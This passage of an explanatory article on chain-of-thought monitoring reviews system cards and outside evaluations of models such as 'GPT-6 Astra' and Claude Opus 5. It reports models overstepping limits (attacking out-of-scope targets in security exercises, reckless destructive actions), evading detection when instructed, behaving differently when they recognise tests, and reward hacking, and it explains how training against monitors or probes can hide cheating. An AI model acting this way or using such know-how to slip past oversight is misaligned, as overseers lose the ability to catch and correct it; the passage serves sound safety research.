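The measurements are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A second model acts as the monitor and answers questions about what Astra did, using only the written reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which is

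share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 90% of real cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that read only the reasoning and monitors that read everything both scored lower for Astra than for Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher for Astra. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap largely closed on several tests when OpenAI compared longer texts, but it remained on two. On those two, a change to the situation shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to the change.

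Astra also needs written reasoning less often. OpenAI found that the model could do many more tasks with reasoning switched off, and cites UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests suggesting that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity, which applies only to tasks too long for the model to do without written reasoning.

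Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can control its written reasoning could in principle write something misleading, so harmless-looking reasoning is now less reassuring. These results don't show that Astra misrepresents its reasoning in ordinary use.

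Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that don't require written reasoning.

OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because it behaved better in other tests. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. The monitor may be worse at detecting Astra's misbehaviour, but this would explain the whole difference only if it were less than half as likely to catch a serious case from Astra as one from Sol. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting someone's data, but it is harder to rule out for subtle ones.

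It is still unclear why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. Press reports suggested that it is a looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before writing each token. If a model ran 80 layers three times, it could carry out up to 240 dependent steps without writing them out. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed these reports and is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the greater control. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

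Google DeepMind reported a similar but smaller change. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the company found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though the model's reasoning was still legible and informative.

### Internal readings before release

A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include analyses of the model's internals. Some of these analyses looked for representations of being tested, and others suppressed those representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

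Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that it told testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* puts the rate of such remarks at about 13% and reports that representations of concepts like "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. This may matter because, in Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail test, the same model behaved worse without the test-related words in its J-space.

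A model's written reasoning can give a different picture from its internal states. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 voiced awareness of being tested less often than Opus 4.5. Other evidence, some of it from the model's internals, suggested that it could still often tell tests from real use. Someone who read only its reasoning might have concluded that the tests had become more trustworthy. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common.

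The model may behave worse when it doesn't recognise a test, but the suppression may also have damaged other parts of its computation. Suppressing unrelated representations of the same size would help distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic later looked for more concepts in Claude Mythos Preview. It searched training transcripts for internal features linked to deception, distress, awareness of tests and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the model's card. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that internal analyses indicate it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time.

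This finding is evidence against treating every such action as an innocent mistake. But without an intervention, an active representation isn't enough to show that the model was "aware", and the representation might be of a broader concept than its label suggests, such as danger.

Anthropic uses these readings in its risk judgements mostly to check other evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the internal analyses under the heading "Reliability of this assessment". They help to decide how far to trust the behavioural tests and don't produce a separate risk score. Anthropic rates the alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the same rating, though it puts the risk higher than for earlier Sonnet models. It also reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has modest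 effects on behaviour.

A modest effect in invented scenarios is therefore reassuring only if the scenarios resemble the situations that matter and the researchers suppressed the right representations. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, an outside critique, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts on that model are more confident than its methods justify. It objects that monitors miss reasoning the model doesn't write down, that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being tested, and that many of the evaluators are models from the same family, which may share its blind spots.

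Davies and Bearman note that for Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic compared monitors that could read the written reasoning with monitors that could not. This comparison measures how much the text helps a monitor, not what the model represents internally.

### Training against a reading

A developer who finds signs of cheating in a model's reasoning might be tempted to penalise them during training. The training objective would then be something like

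reward = task score − λ × (1 if the monitor flags the run, otherwise 0)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without the signs that the monitor detects. Both raise the reward, and the second also keeps whatever score the cheating earned.

The invented figures below show what can happen when training produces a little of the first and a lot of the second.

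| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 20% | 15% |
| Cheating runs that the monitor flags | 90% | 10% |
| Honest runs that the monitor flags | 5% | 5% |
| All runs that the monitor flags | 22% | 6% |
| Chance that an unflagged run involves cheating | 2.6% | 14.3% |

Flags fall by almost three quarters, though cheating falls by only one quarter. A clean reading also means much less than before.

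The same can happen with activations. Suppose two activations both equal c, later layers use their sum, and a probe reads only the first. Training against the probe could change the pair from (c, c) to (0, 2c). The probe would then detect nothing, but the later layers would receive the same sum.

Indirect pressure can have similar effects. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may also change the reasoning. If developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, they may select for models whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. Showing the reasoning to users could also put the company under pressure to make it look harmless. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out training on the reasoning, since it might also teach models to reason more safely.

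OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of the written reasoning. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic refers to its "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Neither statement covers probes or other readings of activations. Astra's case suggests that avoiding such grading may not be enough, because the model's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning even though, as far as OpenAI can tell, nothing graded that reasoning directly.

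### Checks from outside

Developers run most of these tests themselves, on models and data that outsiders can't obtain. Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They gave all three full marks for reporting how much the written reasoning helps a monitor, but only partial marks for outside access, readability, faithfulness and detection of harmful behaviour. The companies also define and measure these things differently, so their results are hard to compare.

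*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate how legible and complete a piece of reasoning is. An outsider would still need the raw text of the reasoning to use it.

UK AISI tested Astra in simulated security exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500. In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time, but still often went beyond it. The presence of a concept in the reasoning therefore didn't show that the model would act on it. Astra also often considered whether the exercise was simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the model's actions.

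METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined developers' internal models and the models' raw reasoning in a pilot earlier in 2026. In October it published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report and an account of an exercise that tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. Davies and Bearman cite the exercise as evidence that such monitoring has gaps in coverage. They recommend that their own audit be repeated with deeper access, either by evaluators working inside the companies or by an independent verification body.

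Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo found that, at one reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Because Astra voiced this awareness so often and the testing period was so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. A comparison with Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, would have been more useful than the one with GPT-5.5, but Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning.
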